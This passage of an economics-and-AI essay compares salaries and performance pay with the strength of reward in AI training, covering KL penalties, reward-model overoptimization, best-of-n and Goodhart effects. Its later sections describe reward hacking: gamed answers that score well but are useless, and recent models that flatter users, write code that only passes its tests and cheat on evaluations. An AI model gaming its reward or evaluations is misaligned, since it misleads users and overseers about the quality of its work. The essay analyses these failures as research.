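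Bounties produced a lot of enforcement, but they didn't reduce resistance to unpopular laws and may have increased it. People who knew that an official profited from catching them had little reason to trust him or to obey when he wasn't looking. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Parrillo writes that lawmakers wanted the public to stop seeing officials as "an opponent to be outsmarted". Congress put federal marshals and district attorneys on salaries in 1896, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The attorneys' pay had depended on how many cases they prosecuted. Their new salaries were $2,500 to $5,000 a year, according to the government's *History of the Office of the United States Attorney*.

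Convictions are easy to count, so difficulty in measuring output can't be the reason for these reforms. The problem was that the count left out the public's willingness to obey. In terms of Baker's model, an extra conviction raised the measure but could reduce that willingness, much as fake accounts damaged the bank. None of the models includes another reason to pay salaries, which applies even if they don't change an official's behaviour. A prosecutor who brought exactly the same cases on a salary would have been easier to trust, because nobody could suspect him of bringing them for the money.

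This is a historian's reading of why lawmakers acted, and it doesn't prove that salaries made people more law-abiding. For that claim, Parrillo draws on modern research in psychology and sociology, which suggests that people are more likely to comply with an authority whose motives they think are disinterested. He also rejects the older view that salaries came with the growth of bureaucracy, in which officials climb a career ladder under close control from above. In America, career ladders and close control often came long after salaries, if at all, and district attorneys still have to win an election every few years.

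### Is difficulty in measuring quality the main reason?

If employers pay salaries mainly to protect workers from bad luck, pay should depend less on results in jobs where luck matters more. Equation (7) implies the same, because a noisier measure lowers the best rate. But Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, points out that the data suggest incentives are stronger in more uncertain jobs. He argues that a firm that knows what its workers should be doing can tell them to do it and check that they have. A firm that doesn't know has to leave the decisions to them, so it pays by results to stop them from abusing this freedom.

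A laboratory experiment partly supports the older theory. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González had some participants act as employers and others as workers. When results became noisier, the employers raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. The workers then produced substantially more despite their weaker incentives, which the theory doesn't predict. Outside the laboratory, the effect of risk may be hard to see because uncertain jobs also tend to give workers more freedom.

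Prendergast's argument works for a salesperson in a new territory, whose firm can't say which customers to visit but can count her sales. It doesn't work for a judge, because nobody can specify in advance how to decide a difficult case or count the good decisions afterwards. When an employer can neither give detailed instructions nor pay by results, a salary is the better choice according to the multitask theory. So the evidence fits the risk explanation poorly, but it is consistent with the measurement explanation if the available measures leave out parts of the job and aren't just noisy.

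The measurement explanation fits American doctors less well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that incentives for both quality and volume should be weak when quality is hard to measure and competes with volume for a doctor's time. Reid and colleagues say that quality bonuses are small partly because it is hard to measure one doctor's quality reliably from the limited number of patients she sees. But the organizations that pay these small bonuses base most of her pay on volume, so the volume incentive is strong where the model implies it should be weak. Malpractice law, licensing and doctors' own standards may keep quality up, or volume and quality may not compete as much as the model assumes.

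Custom seems to be part of the reason doctors are paid for volume. Leaders of medical practices have attributed this kind of pay partly to doctors' familiarity with it and partly to insurers' use of fee-for-service. But among the 15 organizations that reported their revenue, Reid and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of revenue that came from fees and the share of doctors' pay that depended on volume. With only 15 organizations, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

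Bargaining and politics probably matter too. Besley and Ghatak report that incentive pay is considerably higher in American private schools than in public ones. A good lesson is presumably as hard to measure in either, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps unions or how easily parents can leave. According to Igwe, among doctors who own part of their practice, women received 43% of their income as salary and men 32%. Some of this gap reflects the specialties that men and women choose, but it is large for people in the same profession.

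The last rival explanation is that salaries attract people who care about the work. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model organizations that exist for a purpose other than profit, such as public agencies and charities. An organization that hires people who share its purpose has less need for strong incentives, because they would do much of the work anyway. In the terms of the second section, it chooses workers with high baseline motivation. But it may resist change, since its staff joined because they liked what it was already doing.

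The best evidence on teachers points the other way. Before the Pakistani bonus trial, Brown and Andrabi let 2,480 teachers choose between a flat raise and one based on performance, and implemented their choices in a random sample of schools. The teachers who chose performance pay had already been raising their pupils' scores by more than the others, even after controlling for their principals' opinions of them. Performance pay also had nearly nine times as large an effect on test scores for these teachers as for those who chose the flat raise.

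The teachers who chose performance pay were slightly more likely to collaborate with colleagues than those who didn't, and about as willing to volunteer. J-PAL reported that the harmful changes in teaching came mainly from the teachers who hadn't chosen it. Brown and Andrabi estimate that counting the movement of better teachers into the bonus schools doubles the effect of the bonus on test scores. "Better" here mostly means better at raising test scores, so a flat wage may still attract teachers with other strengths. But the trial doesn't support the idea that offering a bonus drives away dedicated teachers.

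None of these explanations accounts for every profession. The difficulty of measuring quality explains judges' salaries well. Officials lost their fees mainly because fees damaged public trust and harmed people who weren't paying, and custom explains much of how doctors are paid.

### Limits on outside work

A salary leaves people free to spend their time on whatever they like best, including work for somebody else. Suppose an hour of a professor's time is worth $60 to her university. She can also consult for companies, and the first hour each week is worth $95 to her, with each further hour worth $10 less. On a fixed wage, consulting doesn't reduce her pay, so she continues until another hour is worth nothing to her. If the university pays her for each hour of useful work, she stops sooner.

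| Rate for university work | Hours of consulting | Value of consulting to her | Value lost to the university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 10 | $500 | $600 |
| $20 | 8 | $480 | $480 |
| $40 | 6 | $420 | $360 |

At a rate of $40, consulting is worth more than it costs, so the university should allow it and both sides can share the gain. On a fixed wage, it costs more than it is worth, so the university should forbid it and pay her enough to accept the rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 3 is the general result that employers should allow more outside activities when the incentive to do the main job is stronger. Their Proposition 4 is that when the main job is harder to measure, the best rate is lower, so the employer should allow fewer outside activities. This is why a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands during the day than a clerk on a salary.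 Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.

The best rule in this example would be a limit of four hours a week, which would gain the professor $320 and cost the university $240. In the model, though, an employer can ban an activity but can't ration it, because a ban is easier to enforce. American lawmakers likewise banned officials' fees altogether, which Parrillo calls crude but easy to administer. A ban can also remove something useful, such as the help settlers wanted with their forms. In the model, an activity's value doesn't settle whether to forbid it, because a very valuable activity may also tempt people to spend far too much time on it.

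### Dividing the work

An employer can also put the measurable and unmeasurable parts of the work into different jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a school where one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches higher-order thinking. The school could then pay the first teacher for test scores, because she has no other teaching to neglect.

Their model has two identical workers and many small tasks. Proposition 5 shows that the employer should make only one worker responsible for each task, since paying both for the same result would make both workers' pay depend partly on the same luck. Propositions 6 and 7 show that one worker should do all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and less work, and the other should do the rest.

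An example with invented numbers shows why. Two tasks have accurate measures, with a noise of 1 each, and two have poor measures, with a noise of 9 each. Workers can switch attention freely between their own tasks, so a worker must earn the same rate on all of them. The cost of risk is proportional to the squared rate times the noise in the worker's pay.

| Jobs | Noise in each worker's pay | Risk if both rates are 1 | Risk if the rates are 0.9 and 1.1 |
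| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each worker has one accurate and one poor measure | 10 and 10 | 20 | 20.2 |
| One worker has both poor measures | 18 and 2 | 20 | 17 |

Dividing tasks between two workers by how measurable they are helps only if the employer lowers the rate for the worker whose tasks are harder to measure and raises it for the other. The first then works a little less and the second a little more, so the total amount of work stays roughly the same while the risk falls.

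Federal courts had something like this division for more than a century. Judges had salaries, while district court clerks earned fees for services that were easy to count. Congress nevertheless moved the clerks to salaries in 1919, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Salaries for Clerks of Court*, so difficulty measuring their work can't have been the reason.

Many jobs can't be divided into separate jobs for the tasks that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. An orthopaedic surgeon, for example, often decides whether a patient needs an operation and then performs it. The operations are easy to count, but it is much harder to judge whether they were needed. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that their model exaggerates how freely employers can separate tasks. The model also assumes that tasks always compete for attention, so it leaves out cases where one task helps with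 another, as when a teacher learns how her pupils think by teaching them to read.

### Promotion and reputation

People on a salary may still work hard because good results will raise their pay later. Economists call this motive career concerns, and Holmström analysed it in a 1999 paper. Suppose employers don't know how talented a new lawyer is and learn from her results, which also depend on effort and luck. Competing firms pay her each year what they expect her to produce. If she works harder this year, her results improve, firms think she is more talented, and her salary rises in every later year.

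Suppose a lawyer has a thirty-year career, there is no interest, and luck varies as much from year to year as talent does between lawyers. An extra dollar of output in her first year raises her salary by 50 cents in the second year, 33 cents in the third, 25 cents in the fourth and so on, which adds up to about $3 over her career. An extra dollar of output is worth about $1.07 in later pay in her tenth year, about 40 cents in her twentieth, and nothing in her last. So a young professional on a salary may have a stronger incentive than someone on a full piece rate, but the incentive almost disappears near the end of a career. Firms expect every new lawyer to work long hours, so doing so doesn't make her look more talented. But if she worked less, they would take her weaker results as a sign of less talent.

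Career concerns don't solve the multitask problem, because they reward only what future employers can see. A junior professor builds a reputation through publications, which other universities can read, and gains much less from careful teaching, which they can't observe. Her salary doesn't depend on either, but she may still shift effort towards research, as she would if she earned a bonus for each paper. A federal judge has a job for life and few chances of promotion, so she has little to gain from impressing anyone. Her incentives are closer than the professor's to those of the fixed wage in Proposition 1, and her work depends more on her baseline motivation.

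### Judgement by superiors

A head of department often knows who does careful work, even if she couldn't prove it to a court. She can promise to reward it, but nobody can enforce the promise, so employees can trust it only if she would lose by breaking it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed such promises in a 1994 paper on subjective performance measures.

Suppose an employer promises a $5,000 bonus for good work that only he and the employee can recognize. If he breaks the promise, he saves $5,000 but permanently loses his staff's trust, which is worth, say, $600 a year to him. At an interest rate of 10%, losing $600 a year forever is equivalent to losing $6,000 today, so he pays the bonus. At 15%, it is equivalent to losing $4,000, so he is better off breaking the promise. A firm that might close soon or a manager who is about to leave has a similar incentive to break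 a promise.

A fairly good objective measure can make this worse. If the employer can still pay by the measure after he loses his staff's trust, that trust is worth less to him, perhaps $400 a year, and the $5,000 promise is no longer believable even at 10%. In other cases the measure and the promise work together, because the measure provides part of the incentive and the employer can promise less.

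Some supervisors also let their personal feelings about subordinates affect their evaluations, as Prendergast (2002) describes in *Uncertainty and incentives*. The Pakistani managers did this when they rated men above comparable women. Comparing colleagues can filter out luck that affects them all, but Holmström warns that people who compete in this way may stop helping each other. Even so, managers' judgement worked at least as well as test scores in the Pakistani trial.

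### What happens when there is only the salary

Teachers and health workers in many poorer countries have little besides a salary to make them do their jobs. Nazmul Chaudhury and colleagues (2006) organized surprise visits to schools and clinics in six countries, including India, Peru and Uganda. They found that many teachers were absent and that health workers were absent even more often, yet dismissal for absence was very rare. Brown and Andrabi cite a survey in which Pakistani teachers were at school only 89% of the time. They add that public schools can rarely dismiss bad teachers and may not know who they are.

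Such a teacher has little reason to do the job well beyond her baseline motivation. Her reputation doesn't matter if no other school asks about it, her head teacher's opinion doesn't matter if he can neither reward nor dismiss her, and rules against other work don't matter if nobody enforces them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor would still work some hours under these conditions, but the theory doesn't ensure that those hours would be enough for a school to function.

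Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) tested a partial remedy in rural India, in informal schools that usually had a single teacher. In a randomly chosen half of the schools, a pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, using a tamper-proof camera that recorded the time. The teacher's pay depended on how many days she attended. Absence fell sharply and the children's test scores rose. Teachers who came because of the money taught about as much while they were there as teachers in the other schools.

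This incentive worked even though it ignored the quality of teaching. An absent teacher can't teach basic skills or encourage curiosity, so the extra attendance took little or nothing away from the unmeasured work. Besides a fixed salary or a bonus for test scores, a school can therefore tie part of a teacher's pay to the few things that all good work requires, if it can check them cheaply, and keep the rest fixed.

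Paying for attendance does much less where people already turn up. Quebec's daily rate also paid specialists for being present, and more of their patients returned to hospital or died. Supervision can sometimes replace cameras. In the Pakistani private schools, where managers could see who was absent and could give raises, basing raises on managers' judgment also improved attendance.

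## What in AI training corresponds to the strength of an incentive?

The strength of a teacher's incentive to raise test scores is how much of their pay depends on those scores. In AI training, the equivalent is how far the developer lets a reward move the model from its earlier behaviour. When training includes a KL penalty on that movement, incentive strength is one divided by the penalty's weight, and a penalty too heavy for the model to change at all corresponds to a fixed wage. This mapping explains why a little training on a flawed reward can help while a lot does harm. It fits less well where the economics depends on what a worker wants, fears or does outside the job.

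### The KL penalty as the cost of effort

A language model can give many answers to the same question, each with some probability, and reward-based training changes those probabilities. Let p0(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the score that the answer earns. Training with a KL penalty tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

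average R − β·KL

Here β is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that stood for the teacher's salary. KL is the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and large if the model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave.

Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the average score by the difference between their scores. It changes the penalty by β times the difference between their log ratios. At the best set of probabilities, these two changes are equal for every pair of answers, so R(y) − β·log(p(y)/p0(y)) has the same value for all of them. Rearranging gives

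p(y) = p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version with β written out. The "Bayesian" reading treats the reference model as a starting belief and the reward as evidence. A heavy penalty makes the evidence weak, so, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, the update is modest.

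Dividing the training objective by β gives (1/β) × average R − KL. The teacher chose her effort to maximize her rate multiplied by her score, minus the cost of her effort, so 1/β corresponds to her rate and KL to her cost. As β grows, 1/β approaches zero and the model's behaviour approaches the reference model's, which corresponds to baseline motivation. As β approaches zero, the model gives only its highest-scoring answers.

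Only the ratio R/β appears in the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. We therefore can't judge the strength of the incentive from a penalty weight of β = 0.1 without knowing the scale of the scores, just as we can't judge the strength of a $50-per-point bonus without knowing how many points a teacher can gain.

Strengths also add up over repeated training. If the developer uses the trained model as the new reference and trains it again on the same reward, the second round multiplies each probability by exp(R/β) again. Two rounds at β = 2 produce the same model as one round at β = 1.

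### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives three kinds of answer to a question. Of the reference model's answers, 60% are good, 39% are mediocre, and 1% are gamed, which means they score well with the reward model but aren't useful. The reward model gives the three kinds scores of 1, 0 and 3, and their true values are 1, 0 and −2.

At β = 2, the good answers get a weight of 0.60 × exp(0.5), or 0.989. The mediocre ones stay at 0.39, and the gamed ones get 0.01 × exp(1.5), or 0.045. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.424, gives the second row of the table.

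| β | 1/β | Good | Mediocre | Gamed | Average score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.87 | −0.41 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, while the average true value rises slightly and then falls sharply. True value is highest when β is about 1.94, and when β is below about 1.09, it is lower than it was without training.

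Mild training helps because it mostly turns mediocre answers into good ones. By β = 0.5 there are hardly any mediocre answers left, so gamed answers can become more common only by replacing good ones. A gamed answer scores two points more than a good one, so training multiplies the ratio of gamed to good answers by exp(2/β), which is 2.7 at β = 2, 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5.

A developer who tested this reward on the reference model's answers would find little wrong with it, because the correlation between score and true value among those answers is 0.59. Among the model's answers at β = 1, the correlation is −0.56. The average true value peaks exactly where the correlation among the model's current answers falls to zero, because beyond that point training towards higher scores makes the answers worse. Gibbons made the same point about performance measures at work, that a correlation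 observed before anybody is paid for the measure may not hold once they are.

The best strength also depends on the reference model. If only 0.1% of its answers were gamed and 39.9% were mediocre, the best β would be about 0.74 and the average true value would reach 0.79. A reference model that rarely games the reward allows a much stronger incentive on the same flawed reward, much as a school can offer a larger bonus if its teachers rarely think of drilling.

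### Stopping early, smaller steps and best-of-n

Developers can also limit a reward's influence without a penalty, by running fewer training steps or lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model's parameters. The formula describes a model that has finished training, and stopping early leaves the model only part of the way there.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that the KL distance between the trained model and the reference model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of training about quadrupled the distance. When the KL penalty was varied, true quality depended only on this distance. At the same distance, models trained with the penalty earned higher scores from the reward model, but their true quality was no higher. The penalty therefore had the same effect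 on quality as stopping early, although the paper warns that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

Gao and colleagues' training algorithm also had a built-in penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the model, rather than from the original. This slows the model's drift, and it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did. They say they don't know why.

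In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The model's parameters do not change. With n = 1 the reward has no influence, which corresponds to the fixed wage. When no two answers tie, the KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the model's original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

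In the worked example, a gamed answer wins if any of the n answers is gamed, and a good answer wins if at least one is good and none is gamed. The average true value is therefore 3 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.39ⁿ − 2.

| n | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.55 |
| 50 | −0.18 |

Choosing the best of four does better here than any value of β, because selection depends only on the ranking. A gamed answer that leads by two points wins no more often than one that leads by a hundredth of a point, whereas exp(R/β) magnifies large leads. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n but used far more KL to get there, so KL isn't a common unit for comparing the two methods. A developer can adjust the strength within one method but can't easily work out the equivalent strength in another.

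### How true quality rises and then falls

Nobody can list in advance the answers that will fool a real reward model, so researchers have to find the shape of the curve by experiment. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

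True quality first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, the curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. A larger reward model had a smaller b and so a gentler decline. On the best-of-n curve, quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL. On the reinforcement learning curve, it takes about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL, to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

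Training the reward models on more data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, since it started from a better position, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that more capable models will exploit a flawed reward sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both very small by today's standards, and they caution that a system able to manipulate the reward model deliberately might not follow these curves. Their setup also leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and the answers that are good for them, because it defined an answer's true quality as the score the large reward model gave it.

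*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) takes its name from the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the paper gives a geometric explanation of why optimizing a flawed reward leads away from what the designer wanted. A system's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, so the flawed reward and the true reward are each a direction in which to push those frequencies. Baker's model compares a performance measure with true value in a similar way, but here the frequencies have limits. Training can raise both rewards for a long way, until the system reaches a limit where raising the flawed reward further can lower the true one. In the worked example, this happens on a small scale when the mediocre answers run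 out.

Since then, researchers have found the same curve in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted GPT-4's judgments of the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization persisted even when training discouraged long answers, a common way to score well without being more useful.

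Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the gain in true quality from training is at most

σ·√(2·min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much quality varies between answers, D is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Below the data's limit, gains grow with the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues had found. Above it, more optimization gains nothing. The limit rises very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the most that training can achieve by only 38%.

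Their experiments used a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, as the source of truth, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the predicted square root of log M, though plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. They used best-of-n and a calculated version of the KL formula, so they have not yet tested the law on models that have gone through training, or on human judgements.

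The reward model in the proof gives each answer its expected true quality given the data, so optimizing against it can stop helping but can't do harm on average. Quality falls only if the reward model systematically overrates some answers that the trained model can find, as happened with the gamed answers worth −2.

### Wang and Huang's model of effort

The KL formula says nothing about effort, which is central to Wang and Huang's model. The AI divides a fixed total of effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K, and each extra unit of effort on a dimension improves it by less than the one before. The designer values dimension i at wi, and the evaluation rewards it at ri if it covers it. The AI acts as though its own weight on each dimension were

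- λ·ri + (1 − λ)·wi if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)·wi if it doesn't

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour in place of the designer's aims.

Under Proposition 1, whenever λ is above zero and K is less than N, the AI puts less effort into every uncovered dimension than the designer would want (or none, if the designer would want none), and its work is worth less overall. In the proof, the ratio of the AI's weight to the designer's is 1 − λ for an uncovered dimension and 1 − λ + λ·ri/wi, which is always larger, for a covered one. Since total effort is fixed, only relative weights matter, so effort moves from the uncovered dimensions to the covered ones.

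Suppose there are two dimensions, and the designer values each at 1. The evaluation covers only one of them and rewards it at 1. Total effort is 1, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it.

| λ | Effort on covered dimension | Effort on uncovered dimension | Value to designer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |

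At λ = 0.5, the AI neglects the uncovered dimension badly, but the designer loses only 5% of the value.

The model's weakness is in the top row, where an AI with λ = 0 already shares the designer's aims and works as hard as any other, so training could only make it worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher also worked without a bonus, but they left open how much she would do and let a bonus raise her total effort. If an unrewarded AI uses only half as much effort, its work is worth 1.00, and the AI with λ = 0.5 is clearly better. A raw pretrained model looks more like this half-effort AI than the one in the top row.

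Wang and Huang would probably dispute this, because they credit training on human feedback with lowering λ. But their model doesn't explain how, and their proposed way of measuring λ has another problem. It compares an AI's behaviour under evaluation with its behaviour the rest of the time. A chatbot that has thoroughly learned to flatter will flatter people in both situations, so by this test its λ is zero, meaning it shares the designer's aims perfectly. Their λ measures something like how much an employee's behaviour depends on whether the boss is watching, whereas 1/β describes how much a reward has changed the model.

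The same assumption undermines their second main result, about AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so ten tools can create 55 dimensions and a hundred tools 5,050. If developers can run only five checks for each tool, their coverage falls from 91% to 10%. Wang and Huang cite Proposition 1 to conclude that reward hacking grows without limit as coverage shrinks, but the proposition doesn't establish this. In the square-root example with many equally valuable dimensions and λ = 0.5, the designer loses about 5% of the ideal value when the evaluation covers half of them and about 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. The model assumes the AI shares the designer's aims, so with almost no evaluation the AI falls back on those aims. Agents with many tools may well be harder to train safely, but this argument doesn't show why.

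An employer can only guess how a contract will redirect a worker, but a developer can calculate how a reward model's score responds to each feature of an answer. Wang and Huang use this to define an index, the AI's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's, which could flag likely problems such as flattery before release. Ranking dimensions by this index is useful, but they go too far in claiming that the AI under-invests wherever the index is below 1. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. In the two-dimension example, if the evaluation rewards the dimension it measures at 0.5 instead of 1, the index there is 0.75, yet that dimension still gets 69% of the effort when the ideal is 50%.

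### Models in which some optimization helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make the opposite assumption about the unrewarded agent. Their robot has no inherent connection to what people want and changes the world only to raise a score. The score covers some of the things people care about, and limited resources force trade-offs between those things and the rest.

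"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. As its score rises, the site could pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, the best possible. If nothing can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is less than it started with. The starting point and the path are invented for illustration.

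Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can be far worse. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually takes total value below any given level if moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one unrewarded quantity can fall far enough. In their model, as in the KL example, total value rises before it falls, and Gao and colleagues remark that the model produces curves very similar to theirs. It is therefore a better guide than Wang and Huang's model for a developer deciding how much to train on a flawed reward.

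If a robot leaves every unrewarded quantity unchanged, any gain in its score is provably a real gain. Such a robot is hard to build, since the designer may not know what the unrewarded quantities are. The KL penalty is a cruder version of this approach that discourages all change from the reference model, useful or not.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had no formal model of training in 2018, but they drew a second lesson from the economics of contracts, besides that of the teacher's salary. When a contract can't cover everything, it sometimes works to sell the business to the agent. They suggest that a system that labels photographs on a social network could also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose it for bad publicity. Like the owner-driver's contract, this puts a strong incentive on everything at once, and it needs broad measures that somebody can trust. Their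 other example of distortion, from work by Baker and colleagues, is a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to tell customers they need repairs.

More recent papers have begun to supply the mathematics. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 analysis mostly conceptual and sets up a principal-agent problem with the language model as the agent, whose response to a reward includes a penalty much like KL. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also cites the 1991 model. According to Aouad and colleagues, it shows that an agent optimizing over a very large set of possible outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability. None of these papers tests whether a weaker reward would have produced a better model, though an employer would want the equivalent evidence before choosing a salary.

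### Where the comparison breaks down

In Baker's model, a worker on a bonus has to be compensated for her effort, and much of the case against strong incentives comes from that cost. The KL term takes the place of effort in the formula, but nobody experiences it as a burden. A developer who sets β too low doesn't have to compensate the model, so the developer can lose only through worse answers and the cost of computing. Anyone arguing for restraint in training therefore has to show that a low β makes the answers worse.

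A model doesn't mind risk either, so the risk term in equation (7) drops out. Noise matters in training for another reason, which is that optimization partly selects for lucky errors in the score. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

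When quality and measurement noise have equal variances, half of every measured gain is real. That fraction can be small but never negative, so this kind of noise can make training disappointing but not harmful. It justifies a lower bonus for a cautious teacher, but only distortion can justify a heavier penalty for a model, as when a reward model has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and the trained model then writes extremely long ones.

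The deepest difference is that training changes the model itself. The KL formula therefore describes the model's habits, not a choice it makes when asked a question. The effects may also reach beyond the rewarded task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. People can learn such habits too, but a developer, unlike an employer, can go back to a saved copy of the reference model and start again.

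Incentives offered to a finished model don't work much like pay. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks and found that wording the instructions as an incentive had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources on the hardest tasks, such as more time to think, raised success on those tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of wording, but there is little reason to expect one, since a typical deployed model earns nothing for a good answer. This limits the idea of a "salaried" model, because reward acts only during training and a developer can't correct an over-strong incentive afterwards by promising the model a fixed wage.

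Developers needn't worry that a model will neglect its users to take private clients. But promotion, reputation and shame also help keep up a salaried worker's standards, while a model trained with a very large β has only what the reference model had already learned. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference models were trained on answers written by people before any reward was applied. Such examples are the closest equivalent to a worker's upbringing, and how well a weak incentive works depends on their quality.

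## Do current training methods hold back where quality is hard to measure?

Current training methods do hold back in places. Published training recipes mostly remove the KL penalty, or shrink it almost to nothing, when a program can check the model's answers. Some hold back more when the reward comes from human judgement or from a model that imitates it. Recent models flatter users, write code that passes its tests but that a project wouldn't accept, and cheat on evaluations. Training on a flawed measure clearly caused some of these faults, but for the rest, the published evidence shows only that they exist.

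### What happened to the KL penalty

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people gave poor ratings to models trained with a penalty weight of 0 or 2. The best weight was about 0.01 to 0.02. So some restraint helped when the rewards came from a reward model.

Recipes for tasks with checkable answers have since dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains a model on mathematics problems and gives it 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. It argues that the restriction "is not necessary" because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. That explains why the penalty would get in the way, but not whether moving so far does any harm. *DAPO* also lists how much each of its changes added to the model's score on a mathematics competition, which rose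 from 30% to 50% in all, but the list doesn't include removing the penalty.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that a standard algorithm with simple rule-based rewards and no penalty is enough to keep scores rising as training continues. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, includes the penalty in its formula but sets its weight to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for advanced science and mathematics problems, does without the penalty because it requires a copy of the reference model in memory, and the project's two graphics processors couldn't hold both models.

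The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the penalty but made it very weak. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps. The penalty therefore slowed how fast the model changed without keeping it close to its starting point. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a later model, reports that different subjects benefit from different weights, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

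*PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the penalty's weight to 0.04 for mathematics training and found that the model trained for longer before its performance collapsed, but was substantially less accurate. The paper says the penalty stopped the model from exploring and kept it too close to the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that errors increased during training without a penalty in an experiment where reward came only at the end of a task. But that penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model rather than from the base model, and was meant to keep training stable.

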